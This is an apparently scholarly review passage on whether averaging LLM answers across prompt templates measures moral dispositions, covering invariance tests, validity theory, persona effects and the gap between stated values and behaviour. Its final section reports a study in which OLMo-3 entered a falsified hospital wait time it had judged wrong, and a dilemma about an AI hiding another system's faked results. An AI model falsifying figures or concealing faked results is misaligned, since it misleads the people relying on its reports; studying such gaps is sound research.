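Some prompt changes shift every model's answers in the same direction. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 12 models could pick one of a dilemma's two original options or one of two alternatives, such as a compromise. The main prompt told them to consider ethics, practicality and resolving the conflict. When a neutral prompt left out these criteria, all 12 models chose the alternatives less often. Even when all models shift in the same direction, their ranking can change if the shifts differ in size. Removing the criteria also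 changed the question the models were asked, so the result doesn't show the effect of wording alone.

Such differences are more likely to reverse a ranking when the models' scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector tasks, found that changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. The strong and weak models stayed apart, but models in the middle could move several places when their scores changed by 0.01–0.02. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the evaluation prompt never changed the ranking of models on a set of conversations. On a question-answering task, however, rankings from different prompts agreed little, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.18, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

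Neither benchmark tests moral judgement, but the same arithmetic applies to a moral survey. If templates shift each model's probability independently, with a standard deviation of 0.15, then averaging over six templates still leaves a typical error of about 0.09 in the gap between two models, from the templates alone. The survey could distinguish models that score 0.2 and 0.8, but not models that score 0.45 and 0.5.

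### People and models

Comparisons between people and models show some of the clearest failures of invariance, although the tests have weaknesses. Sühr and colleagues examined the personality item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% in GPT-4's.

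The low loading doesn't prove that the item fails to measure differences between models. A hundred runs of GPT-4 all come from one model, so they may differ mostly through sampling noise, with little variation in any trait to measure. Eighteen of the questionnaire's 60 items never varied, and the researchers had to drop them. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they report that other methods, such as giving the model different characters to play, also failed to show invariance.

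The respondents did differ from one another in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), which compared people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire with those of their digital twins. A digital twin is a language model given information about a particular person so that it can answer as that person would. Zhang and Ma based the twins on four models and varied how much information the twins received about each person. Gemma 4 reproduced the five expected groups of items in every condition, which meets the configural level, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in only one.

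No comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance. More than half the items had significantly different loadings. The twins' loadings were often stronger, which may mean that the twins followed the expected personality patterns more closely than real people do. Correcting the average answer to each item removed most of the difference in mean trait scores, but it barely improved the match between individual people and their twins. Adjusting the intercepts can therefore make group averages agree while the items still relate differently to the traits. These results concern personality and imitation, so they don't show how models differ when they give their own moral judgements.

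In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked 374 people and four models to rate, on a scale from −4 to 4, how ethical someone's behaviour was in 30 short scenarios. On the original scenarios, people's average ratings correlated with each model's at 0.97–0.99. After the researchers changed a few words in each scenario, the correlations fell to 0.46–0.64.

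The edits were small on the page but deliberately changed the meaning, as these average ratings show.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

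People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 1.25 for Centaur, the model tuned on psychology experiments, and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models changed their answers too little when the moral question changed, whereas the concern in template studies is that answers vary even though the question stays the same. A model's answers could therefore be stable across templates because it has a firm view or because it overlooked a word that matters.

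The fall in the correlations makes the problem look worse than it is. People had rated every original behaviour about 2 points or more from neutral, so any rater who could tell good acts from bad ones would match their ratings well. Many of the edited behaviours were close to neutral, which makes a high correlation harder to get. Some were also strange, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito". The four models are old, and newer ones may interpret the edits more accurately. Still, the two GPT models reacted to different scenarios, so the effects of the edits differed between models as well as between models and people.

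### Languages

Translating a template changes every word in it. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity and lower on fairness. The size of the changes differed between models, and GPT-5.4's overall profile changed least.

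Missing answers make these comparisons harder. After up to five attempts per item, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 still left 34% of items unanswered in English and 6% in Chinese, so its scores in the two languages come from partly different items. Shao and colleagues also did not match the models on a trait before comparing items, so their results can't separate a change in how an item works from a change in the model's stance.

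Averaging over templates in one language doesn't remove the effect of that language, because all the templates are written in it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) averaged answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire over several prompts in each language, and the same models still had different moral profiles in different languages.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran a formal DIF test in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, but on knowledge and mathematics rather than morals. They tested more than 100 models, each with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in seven. The groups they compared were the same models answering in different languages. A DIF test usually matches groups on ability, but a model's ability may itself depend on the language.

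Dhar and colleagues got round this by using anchor items, which a researcher assumes work the same way in both groups. They chose the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, and used them to put each language on the same scale as English. Of the remaining items, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions showed significant DIF. On the flagged items, DIF shifted the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points on average.

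DIF between languages may not change how models rank. If a translation makes an item harder for every model equally, the models keep their order within that language, and the error affects only comparisons between scores in different languages. Dhar and colleagues used a Rasch fit in one language to select half the items, and the resulting scores ranked new models much as the full test did in other languages, with median correlations of 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for MMLU.

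Moral questions may translate less reliably than arithmetic problems, because a moral term can lack an exact equivalent in another language. The difficulty of MMLU's science questions varied less across languages than that of its other subjects, which is consistent with this concern but doesn't test it.

### What DIF tests can't settle

A DIF test compares items with one another, so its result depends on which items the researcher assumes are unbiased. Suppose group 2's log-odds are 1 higher than group 1's on three items and the same on a fourth. The groups may have the same trait level, with the first three items biased in favour of group 2, or group 2's trait level may be 1 higher, with the fourth item biased against it. Both explanations fit the answers equally well.

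Anchor items settle the matter only if they are unbiased. Choosing the most stable items, as Dhar and colleagues did, is a reasonable start, but biased items can also look stable if the bias affects many of them equally. If group 2's habit of saying "yes" raises its log-odds by 1 on all four items, no item stands out, so the test detects no DIF and the bias looks like a difference in the trait.

Flip pairs can expose this bias. If "yes" favours action 1 in two of the items and action 2 in the other two, the same bias produces differences of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The test can then detect that the difference varies between items, and the average difference in log-odds is zero, as it should be for groups with the same stance. Balancing the templates therefore protects against a shared bias better than searching one-sided templates for DIF.

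Repeated runs of a model are also not independent respondents. Suppose a researcher runs two Claude models and two GPT models 500 times each. At the same trait level, the Claude runs choose action 1 in 50% of cases and the GPT runs in 55%. The difference would be statistically significant (z = 2.2) if the runs were counted as 1,000 independent respondents per family, but an oddity in one of the four models could have caused it.

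Comparing two particular models is easier than comparing model families. The researcher can treat dilemmas as respondents, templates as items and the two models as groups, then check whether a template shifts one model more than the other across many unrelated dilemmas. The result applies only to those two models, but this check addresses the problem in the example of L and M.

A flagged item may also reveal a real moral difference. Suppose one family of models opposes assisted dying more strongly than its general leaning towards cost–benefit reasoning predicts. Every item about assisted dying would show DIF, even if the templates worked perfectly. Putting each dilemma into every template helps separate the two causes. A gap that appears for one dilemma in all the templates suggests a moral difference, while a gap that appears for one template across many dilemmas suggests a wording effect.

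This check still requires judgement, because changing the template can change the moral question, as it did when Elkins and Chun replaced "should" with "should not". Researchers who delete every flagged item would also delete the dilemmas on which models truly disagree, and averaging over the remaining items would make the models look more alike than they are.

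## What would it mean for a model to have a moral disposition?

A model with a moral disposition would lean the same way in circumstances that nobody has tested. An average over templates covers only the answers that researchers have collected, so moving from the average to a disposition takes an argument. Most studies leave the argument unstated, but it seems to run like this:

1. The templates all ask the same moral question.
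2. The model has a disposition on that question, and each answer is the disposition plus an effect of the wording.
3. Across the templates, the wording effects cancel out.
4. The mean of the answers therefore reveals the disposition.

Premise 2 is the one that the arithmetic can most easily hide. The model in the weighting example chose action 1 with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on the format. Its mean is 0.6, and the "wording effects" are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, which add up to zero. Any three numbers can be split this way, including three from dice rolls. If "disposition" is only another name for the mean, the argument cannot fail, but its conclusion adds nothing to the data. If the word refers to something that would also appear elsewhere, premises 2 and 3 need evidence from outside the calculation.

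The main objections attack different steps.

| Step | Objection |
|---|---|
| The templates ask the same question | A small edit can change the moral question, as "should not" does when an act is permissible but not required |
| The model has a disposition | Behaviour may depend so heavily on the situation that no general trait exists |
| The answer is the disposition plus a wording effect | The pattern of change across situations may itself be the disposition |
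| The effects cancel | The templates may share a bias, or some of them may keep the disposition from showing |
| The mean reveals the disposition | A mean exists whatever produced the answers |

### Three readings of the score

Suppose a model's probability of breaking a promise in some dilemma, averaged over prompt templates, is 0.7. If we read that figure as a summary, it describes only the model's answers under the prompts, weights and temperature tested, so no answer to a different prompt could make it wrong.

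If we read the score as a conditional tendency, it is a prediction that the model would usually favour breaking the promise if someone presented the case in other ways. This is close to how philosophers often analyse dispositions. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. The prediction has to come with a stated range of circumstances, because a glass that breaks only under a hammer is not fragile in the ordinary sense. The prediction does not specify whether the tendency comes from one thing inside the model or from hundreds of separate habits.

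The score can be read as reflecting a hidden cause, something in the model that produces its answers, much as the structure of the glass explains why it breaks. This reading makes the strongest claim, and the latent trait θ suggests it.

The readings differ for Model B, which always picks action 1 in three forms and action 2 in the other three. Its score of 0.5 is correct as a summary. The score could also be right on average as a prediction about new wordings, but it would miss that B always picks the same action for a given wording. It is no evidence of a hidden moral cause, because B's answers depend on the form of the question.

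Fragility also shows how a test can mislead. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material survives a blow because the packing masks its fragility. A steel cup wired to an explosive mimics fragility because it would shatter when struck. Prompt templates can likewise mask a moral disposition or mimic one. A model with a habit of saying "no" appears to oppose whatever the question proposes, and a strong preference for one answer letter hides a stance that the model would express in another format.

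Averaging can understate a disposition that some prompt forms mask. Suppose a model chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 in four forms but always answers "B" in the other two, where "B" stands for action 1 in one form and action 2 in the other. The average probability of action 1 is (4 × 0.9 + 0 + 1)/6 = 0.77. The two masked forms balance each other but still pull the score towards 0.5, just as testing a glass in its packing half the time would understate how easily it breaks. Leaving out the masked forms would be better, but only with independent evidence of masking, such as the model choosing the same letter after the options are swapped. Dropping forms just because they disagree with the rest would assume the disposition that the test is meant to establish.

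### Validity as causation

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the clearest standard for the hidden-cause reading. A test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results.

On this account, correlation is not enough for measurement. Suppose that, by an accident of training, the models most inclined to cost–benefit reasoning are also the most inclined to say "yes". A count of each model's yeses would correlate with its moral leaning even if the questions were about the weather. The count would not measure the leaning, because the leaning plays no part in producing it.

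Averaging a model's answers over prompt templates does not show that a disposition produced them. Borsboom (2006) makes the same point about principal component analysis, the method that Plisiecki and colleagues used to find the main dimension in models' questionnaire scores. A principal component, like a mean over templates, is calculated from the observations, whereas a trait is supposed to determine them. Personality researchers have nonetheless described such components as biologically based tendencies with causal force.

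Borsboom's definition requires that the attribute exist and that it cause variation in the scores, but it doesn't limit how much of that variation can come from error. In the earlier example of ten one-sided templates, stance caused some of the variation between models, so the test would meet both conditions even though bias mostly determined the ranking. A test can therefore meet both conditions without its scores being good enough to rank models.

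The requirement that a measured attribute exist is harder to meet for some traits than for others. Lin applies it to a model that endorses "I worry about the future". Human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has shown that language models have these. A moral disposition, if it means only a tendency to judge in a certain direction, presupposes none of them. Saying that a model cares about promises goes beyond describing such a tendency, and an average of the model's choices doesn't support that further claim.

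*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that latent trait models make sense only if the trait is real. It also argues that when such a model describes differences between people, its claim that the trait causes their responses does not apply to the individual person. Similarly, a difference in rule-following might explain why one language model scores higher than another, even if many unrelated habits produce the answers within each model. A valid ranking of language models would therefore not show that any of them has a single moral trait.

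Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, disputes the philosopher Weinberger's objection that any latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within the individual. The disagreement is hard to test in people because nobody can change one person's intelligence and hold everything else fixed. Researchers can come closer with a language model by altering its internal activity and giving it the same dilemmas again. If an alteration moved the model's answers to both halves of every flip pair, and its free-text decisions, towards the same action, that would be evidence of a cause within the model. If it only made the model say "yes" more often, the researchers would have found the source of a bias towards "yes" rather than of a moral disposition.

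### Validity as a network of predictions

An older account suits the conditional reading better. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) define a construct as a postulated attribute that test performance is supposed to reflect. A construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. A typical law gives the probability that someone with the attribute will act in a certain way in a certain situation.

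Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A researcher can use the scores to predict sweating without interpreting what the test measures. But if the researcher claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations, such as academic ambition, become relevant. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with how badly electric shocks disrupt thinking, but not with social class or career aims, the results support the anxiety interpretation and count against the ambition one.

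A moral average needs a similar set of predictions. If a score measures respect for promises, the model should keep promises less often when someone extracted them by threats, or when keeping them would lead to someone's death. The model should make similar choices in free text, and its score should barely correlate with how often it says "yes" to unrelated questions. Adding templates tests none of these predictions. At best, it tests whether the model's answers agree across wordings. Cronbach and Meehl warn that "high internal consistency may lower validity", as happened when one-sided templates raised alpha.

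They also show how to put rough limits on validity. Suppose a moral score correlates at 0.40 with how often a model answers yes to morally neutral questions, which should be irrelevant. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the score's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the score also correlates at 0.60 with free-text decisions, which are a relevant but imperfect measure, that suggests at least 36% is relevant, so the construct accounts for between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative because the free-text decisions might share some of the irrelevant variance.

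This approach is weak because a loose network fits many constructs. A model that refuses to sacrifice one person for five might follow a rule against harm, prefer inaction, or imitate the answers its trainers rewarded, and a few correlations may not distinguish these explanations. Borsboom and colleagues object more generally that validity theory has focused on meaning and correlation and neglected existence and causation. The two accounts can work together in practice, because ruling out rival explanations is also how researchers build a case that a particular cause exists. Cronbach and Meehl accept that researchers adopt a construct without ever proving it correct.

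### Do people have moral traits?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people have such traits. In 1968 Walter Mischel reviewed research on personality and concluded that people's behaviour in one situation only weakly predicts their behaviour in another, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.3. The philosopher John Doris later used this and other evidence to argue for situationism, the view that people mostly lack broad moral traits such as honesty or compassion, though they may have narrow ones, such as honesty in one kind of exam. As Shaw and colleagues point out, many moral tests of language models assume the stability that situationists deny.

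Seymour Epstein gave the best-known statistical reply in 1979. A single act is an unreliable measure, like a single question on an exam, and he found that averages over many occasions were far more stable than single observations. Rushton (1983) called this the principle of aggregation and applied it to 12 areas of research on development, including the consistency of moral character and the link between moral judgement and altruism.

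Both sides can be right about the same data. Suppose people's acts in any two situations correlate at 0.2. By the Spearman–Brown formula, their average over 20 situations would correlate at 0.83 with their average over 20 others, but at only 0.41 with their next single act, because most of the variation in a single act is specific to its situation. Averaging can therefore reveal a general tendency even when it can't reliably predict individual choices.

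This is the best precedent for template averaging, but averaging over many days in one situation shows only that a person behaves consistently in that situation, not that they behave the same way in others. Twenty wordings of a survey question are more like twenty days in the same classroom than twenty different places, so averaging over them can establish a stable tendency to answer such surveys. To support a claim about a general moral disposition, a researcher would also have to aggregate over conversations, tasks and decisions.

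Mischel and Yuichi Shoda objected to a different step in 1995. They argued that a person's pattern of variation across situations is part of their personality and should not be treated as error. Two children at a summer camp may be equally aggressive on average, although one consistently lashes out when teased by other children and the other when warned by adults. Their averages would not show this difference.

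The same thing can happen with dilemmas. The invented figures below give the probability that two models break a promise for different reasons.

| Reason for breaking the promise | Model N | Model P |
|---|---|---|
| To save a stranger's life | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| To spare a friend's feelings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| To avoid a dull evening | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

N's answers depend on the reason for breaking the promise, and P's do not. Ranking models by their overall averages would give N and P the same rank, whereas ranking the dilemmas within N would preserve the pattern that makes it different. So on Mischel and Shoda's view, averaging over wordings to order one model's dilemmas could reveal its disposition, but averaging again over the dilemmas to rank models could hide it.

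### When the situation is only a wording

Model B's choices follow a stable pattern, so B has a real disposition in Mischel and Shoda's sense. But the disposition isn't moral, because the choices vary with labels rather than with features that bear on what someone should do. Teasing gives a child a reason to be angry, whereas changing "Case 1" to "(A)" gives nobody a reason to spare a different pedestrian.

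Doris's doubts apply more easily to models, because situationism is about the influence of trivial circumstances. If the smell of baking can change whether people help a stranger, that is evidence against their having broad compassion. Similarly, it is evidence against a model having a firm stance if changing a label reverses its choice. The unrelated stories in Shaw's experiments closely resemble the circumstances varied in the human studies.

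However, wording and situation are harder to separate for a language model than for a person. A person in a psychology laboratory can see the room, the experimenter and the form, while a model that receives only text has to infer from that text who is asking and why. Lettered options may suggest an exam, and the language of Am I the Asshole suggests a forum with its own customs. A researcher who means to change only the format may therefore change the apparent situation too. This weakens premise 1, because the templates may not be versions of the same question in every respect that matters. It is also a reason to report the answers under each template alongside their mean.

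### The model or the character?

A prompt can also tell a model to answer as someone else. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how much this changes models' answers to moral questions. They gave 15 models the 30 scored questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, one at a time, and had each model answer as 100 different characters based on short descriptions. The models rated each question from 0 to 5, ten times per character, at a temperature of 0.1.

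Moral robustness in the study is the inverse of the typical standard deviation of one character's repeated answers. Moral susceptibility is the standard deviation of different characters' average answers, averaged over the questions. The table converts robustness back into points on the rating scale so the two columns are comparable.

| Model | Spread between repeats | Spread between characters |
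|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Changing the character moved the answers much more than repeating the question did, even in the least robust models. Averaged across all the models, one character scored 4.58 on authority and another scored 1.64. Without a character, the 15 models' scores ranged only from 1.60 to 3.20. Costa and colleagues chose those two characters because they produced large shifts, but the comparison shows that a role can change scores by more than the models differ from one another.

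The term "robustness" could mislead here, because the template never changed and the study therefore measured test–retest stability rather than agreement between wordings. The measure also depends on temperature, and at temperature 0 it would in theory be infinite. At a temperature as low as 0.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5's high figure could reflect either a firm view or only a slight preference.

Costa and colleagues found that the company behind a model accounted for 96% of the variation in (log) robustness. They infer that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training, when developers shape a model's behaviour. That is plausible, but companies also differ in their data and designs, and the study did not compare models before and after those stages. The inference that susceptibility comes from earlier training on text is weaker. Company accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility,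 which was not statistically significant. But with six companies and 15 models, chance alone would produce about 36% on average, so the results don't rule out a sizeable effect.

High susceptibility need not be a fault. A model playing a stern traditionalist should answer differently from one playing a rebel, and those answers are poor evidence of the model's own morals, just as an actor's lines are poor evidence of the actor's. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar case in which people take a test under instructions to tell the truth or to look good to an employer. They argue that if scores vary widely with the instructions, a result can reflect a person's typical behaviour only to a limited extent.

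We therefore need to specify whose disposition a moral score describes. An average collected without a persona describes the default character that the developer trained the model to present. That character may be what matters for people who use a chatbot without changing its role, but a company that gives the model a new role may get different answers. The underlying model has a wider tendency to produce certain answers for certain characters. No single number for "the model's values" captures that tendency, and an average over the 100 characters would only describe an invented group.

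This also threatens premise 2. If the language of a forum or an exam can lead a model to adopt something like a character without an explicit instruction, different templates may measure different characters, and their average might not describe any of them. Costa's results show how large this effect could be, but not that it happens, because every character had an explicit description.

### Disposition and competence

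A stable disposition can still be bad or rest on the wrong considerations. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, call for tests of moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes this as producing appropriate answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations, whereas moral performance requires only appropriate answers. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told the site that talk of moral expertise "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for".

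According to that account, Haas and colleagues want evaluations to use new cases, since models have been trained on the familiar dilemmas and the commentary on them. A model that repeats a textbook verdict could give the same answer in every template without having any general tendency to judge that way. They also want each scenario to appear in several wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they were asked for a multiple-choice answer or a short open reply. Template averaging also varies the prompts, but it then averages out the inconsistency that such a test is meant to expose.

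Their other main request is to vary the relevant and irrelevant details of a case separately. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Suppose one model approves of the lie 90% of the time for a party and 10% of the time to hide a debt, while another approves 50% of the time in both cases. Both average 50%, but only the first model's answers depend on the purpose of the lie. Both would look stable in a test that changed only the day. In Schröder's edited scenarios, GPT-4o-mini barely distinguished shaving an elder from shaming him, which shows why researchers need to test whether answers change with relevant details as well as whether they stay stable when irrelevant ones change.

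Haas and colleagues note that moral standards vary between cultures and fields, so tests of competence may have to differ too. This variation is less of an obstacle to measuring a disposition, because a researcher can establish that a model usually puts loyalty before honesty without deciding whether it should.

Other researchers also want to evaluate more than the model's choice. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), propose evaluating how well a model reasons, how well people can steer it and how consistent it is. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), object that existing tests point out the morally important features in advance. A two-option template does this by presenting a choice and naming the actions. Averaging over many such templates can't show whether the model would notice a broken promise during an ordinary task, when nobody has framed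 it as a dilemma.

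## Does the averaged score predict behaviour in other settings?

There is little evidence that a moral score averaged over prompt templates predicts what a model does outside a survey. Comparisons across models have mostly found weak links between questionnaire scores and behaviour. Within a single model, results range from almost perfect agreement to none, depending on how closely the two tasks resemble each other and which answers the researchers allow.

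### Five kinds of validity evidence

Lin's review in the 2027 *Annual Review of Psychology* describes five kinds of evidence that can support an interpretation of a test score. The table applies them to a moral score averaged over templates.

| Evidence | Question | What the score has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the whole trait? | Hundreds of dilemmas based on a range of moral rules | Situations in which nobody has named the options |
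| Response processes | Does the trait produce the answers? | Flip pairs, which rule out some biases | Evidence that moral considerations produce what remains |
| Internal structure | Do the answers group as theory predicts? | A fairly stable order of dilemmas within some models | A single moral dimension across models |
| Relations to other variables | Does the score correlate with what it should, and only that? | Agreement with other ways of asking | Much evidence from conduct |
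| Consequences | What happens when people use the score? | Almost nothing | Studies of decisions based on the score |

Gaps in a test's content look the easiest to fill. Lin's example of a narrow test is a study of moral reasoning that uses only trolley problems. A researcher can add other dilemmas to such a study, ideally new cases of the kind Haas and colleagues recommend.

A score's relations to other variables provide three types of evidence about its validity. For an honesty score, *convergent* evidence is a correlation with other measures of honesty or closely related traits. *Discriminant* evidence is little or no correlation with unrelated things, such as how often the model says "yes" to neutral questions. *Predictive* evidence is a correlation with later outcomes, such as whether the model admits its mistakes when it carries out tasks with software tools as an agent.

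Huang found agreement between ratings, balanced questions and free text. This is convergent evidence, but only across ways of asking about the same dilemmas.

### Self-description and behaviour in 25 models

The most thorough test of prediction across models concerns non-moral traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras wrote 300 items about language models' behaviour, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Earlier studies had used personality tests written for people, so their failure to predict behaviour may have been due to a poor choice of traits.

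Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Based on these answers, the items fell into five groups, and Contreras treated each group as a trait. Contreras then gave each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these responses, and three language models rated all of them.

| Trait | Cronbach's alpha | Questionnaire and human ratings (95% interval) | Human and model ratings |
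|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.97 | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds judgement) | 0.97 | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses unclear requests) | 0.94 | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | 0.93 | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles and offers) | 0.94 | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.53 |
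| Mean | | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) | 0.51 |

The questionnaire was highly reliable but barely predicted how people rated the models. Four of the five correlations were still between −0.18 and 0.26 after correcting for unreliability, so noise in the ratings does not explain the weak prediction. The questionnaire was worst at predicting ratings of guardedness, even though those were the most reliable ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it far below the average model on guardedness, while the raters placed it slightly above average.

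Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of the highest value possible given the noise in the ratings, but the interval includes zero. Models that described themselves as verbose also did not write noticeably longer answers (the correlation with word count was 0.12).

Twenty-five models is a small sample, and several come from the same developers. Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a true correlation of 0.40. The study therefore can't rule out a useful link for any one trait, although it rules out a moderate link on average across traits. It also doesn't show whether moral answers predict behaviour better than self-descriptions do.

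In the same paper, the models rated statements about themselves in some items and chose among four actions in a short scenario in others. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, even for the same behaviour, with a mean correlation of −0.07. Noise may explain part of this, since there were only five scenarios per behaviour. If the same were true of moral templates, an average over both formats would mix two different rankings.

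Some scores predict what models write. Lin describes a test of whether models associate 5,000 neutral words with positive or negative feelings. Its scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models generated. Both measures concern emotional tone, so the prediction only had to carry over to a fairly similar task.

### Stated values and choices in dilemmas

Studies have compared the moral values a model ranks highly in the abstract with its choices in detailed cases. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between two values at a time from a set of 16, such as privacy and care, and combined the answers from five templates. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system must decide whether to hide another system's faked results so that promising medical trials can continue.

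The ranking of values each model gave when asked directly correlated with the ranking implied by its choices at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly but first in their choices. With only 16 values, a correlation must be at least about 0.5 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, so the results show a lack of agreement, not a reversal. Another model labelled the values each action represented, and any labelling errors would also weaken the match.

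*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and found that the result depends on which answers the models may give. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose a value every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those answers. When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas as well, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below, because too few definite choices remained to rank the values.

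The rise to 0.7 suggests that forced choices between values a model barely distinguishes add noise to its ranking. A template average has the same weakness if every template forces a choice. But the higher figure covers only the comparisons in which the model chose a side. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) excluded Claude from a similar analysis because it stayed neutral on the general questions.

Models that give neutral answers don't always make cautious choices. Harvard's Ash Center reports that four leading models said they felt conflicted about hard dilemmas and then chose decisively.

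*Knowing But Not Doing* comes closer to ordinary use. Its 3,000 situations come from Reddit posts by people who wanted advice, and the models chose among actions that reflect different values. Their choices, averaged over five prompt versions, correlated at 0.32 with their answers to a values questionnaire. The correlation for people was 0.41, so the link is weak in people too. Each correlation compares only ten values, so a single correlation of 0.32 would have a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8.

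The ten models' value profiles in these situations were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair, so there were hardly any differences in those profiles for a questionnaire to predict. The models could still differ on particular dilemmas, because different sets of choices can produce the same profile.

The best evidence of prediction across models also comes from Chiu and colleagues. They compared the values implied by 28 models' choices in the dilemmas with the models' published scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist requests for help with things like cybercrime. Models whose choices favoured privacy, truthfulness and respect more strongly resisted better (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), and those whose choices favoured care, learning and sustainability more strongly resisted less well (−0.48 to −0.55).

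Six of 16 values would rarely be significant by chance alone, although the tests are not independent, because a choice that favours one value counts against another. The pattern could also have a shared cause, since training a model harder against misuse may produce both the choices and the resistance. The score would then still be useful for prediction, but it would not show that a value such as privacy caused the safer behaviour. The score also averages over thousands of situations rather than over wordings of one dilemma.

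### From judgement to action

A model can judge an action wrong and still take it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this with 248 short scenarios, each in two versions. One version asks what a character should do, and the other puts the model in the character's place. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital that will earn a bonus if its average emergency wait is below 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, judged that Dana should enter 38, but in her place it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

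In 19% of the scenarios that seemed to tempt it, OLMo-3 usually took an action it had judged wrong. That rate was 10% when Reblitz-Richardson removed the temptation, and 58% when a system prompt ordered the model to break the rule. In matched pairs of scenarios, the temptation added about 10 percentage points (interval 0 to 19). On a more precise measure, based on token probabilities, the increase was 5 points (2 to 9).

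More templates would probably not have closed this gap. OLMo-3's judgements were noisy, changing on 30% of scenarios when Reblitz-Richardson paraphrased them. But token probability still rose by 8 points on the scenarios where the model gave the same judgement in all four wordings, which is no smaller an increase than before. The format explains part of the basic gap, because the model could reason before judging but had to choose an action with a single letter. It broke the rules less often when it reasoned about the stakes before acting.

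The gap also varied between models. The study detected one in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 7B or GPT-OSS-20B. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B started from the same weights but differ in their later training. Two models could therefore give similar moral judgements in a survey but act differently under pressure, and their survey scores would not show which was safer.

Reblitz-Richardson also describes an earlier comparison by Strakhov and Claude, in which 47.6% of choices reversed between discussing a dilemma and acting on it with tools. Each choice came from one run at temperature 1, so sampling alone would have reversed some choices.

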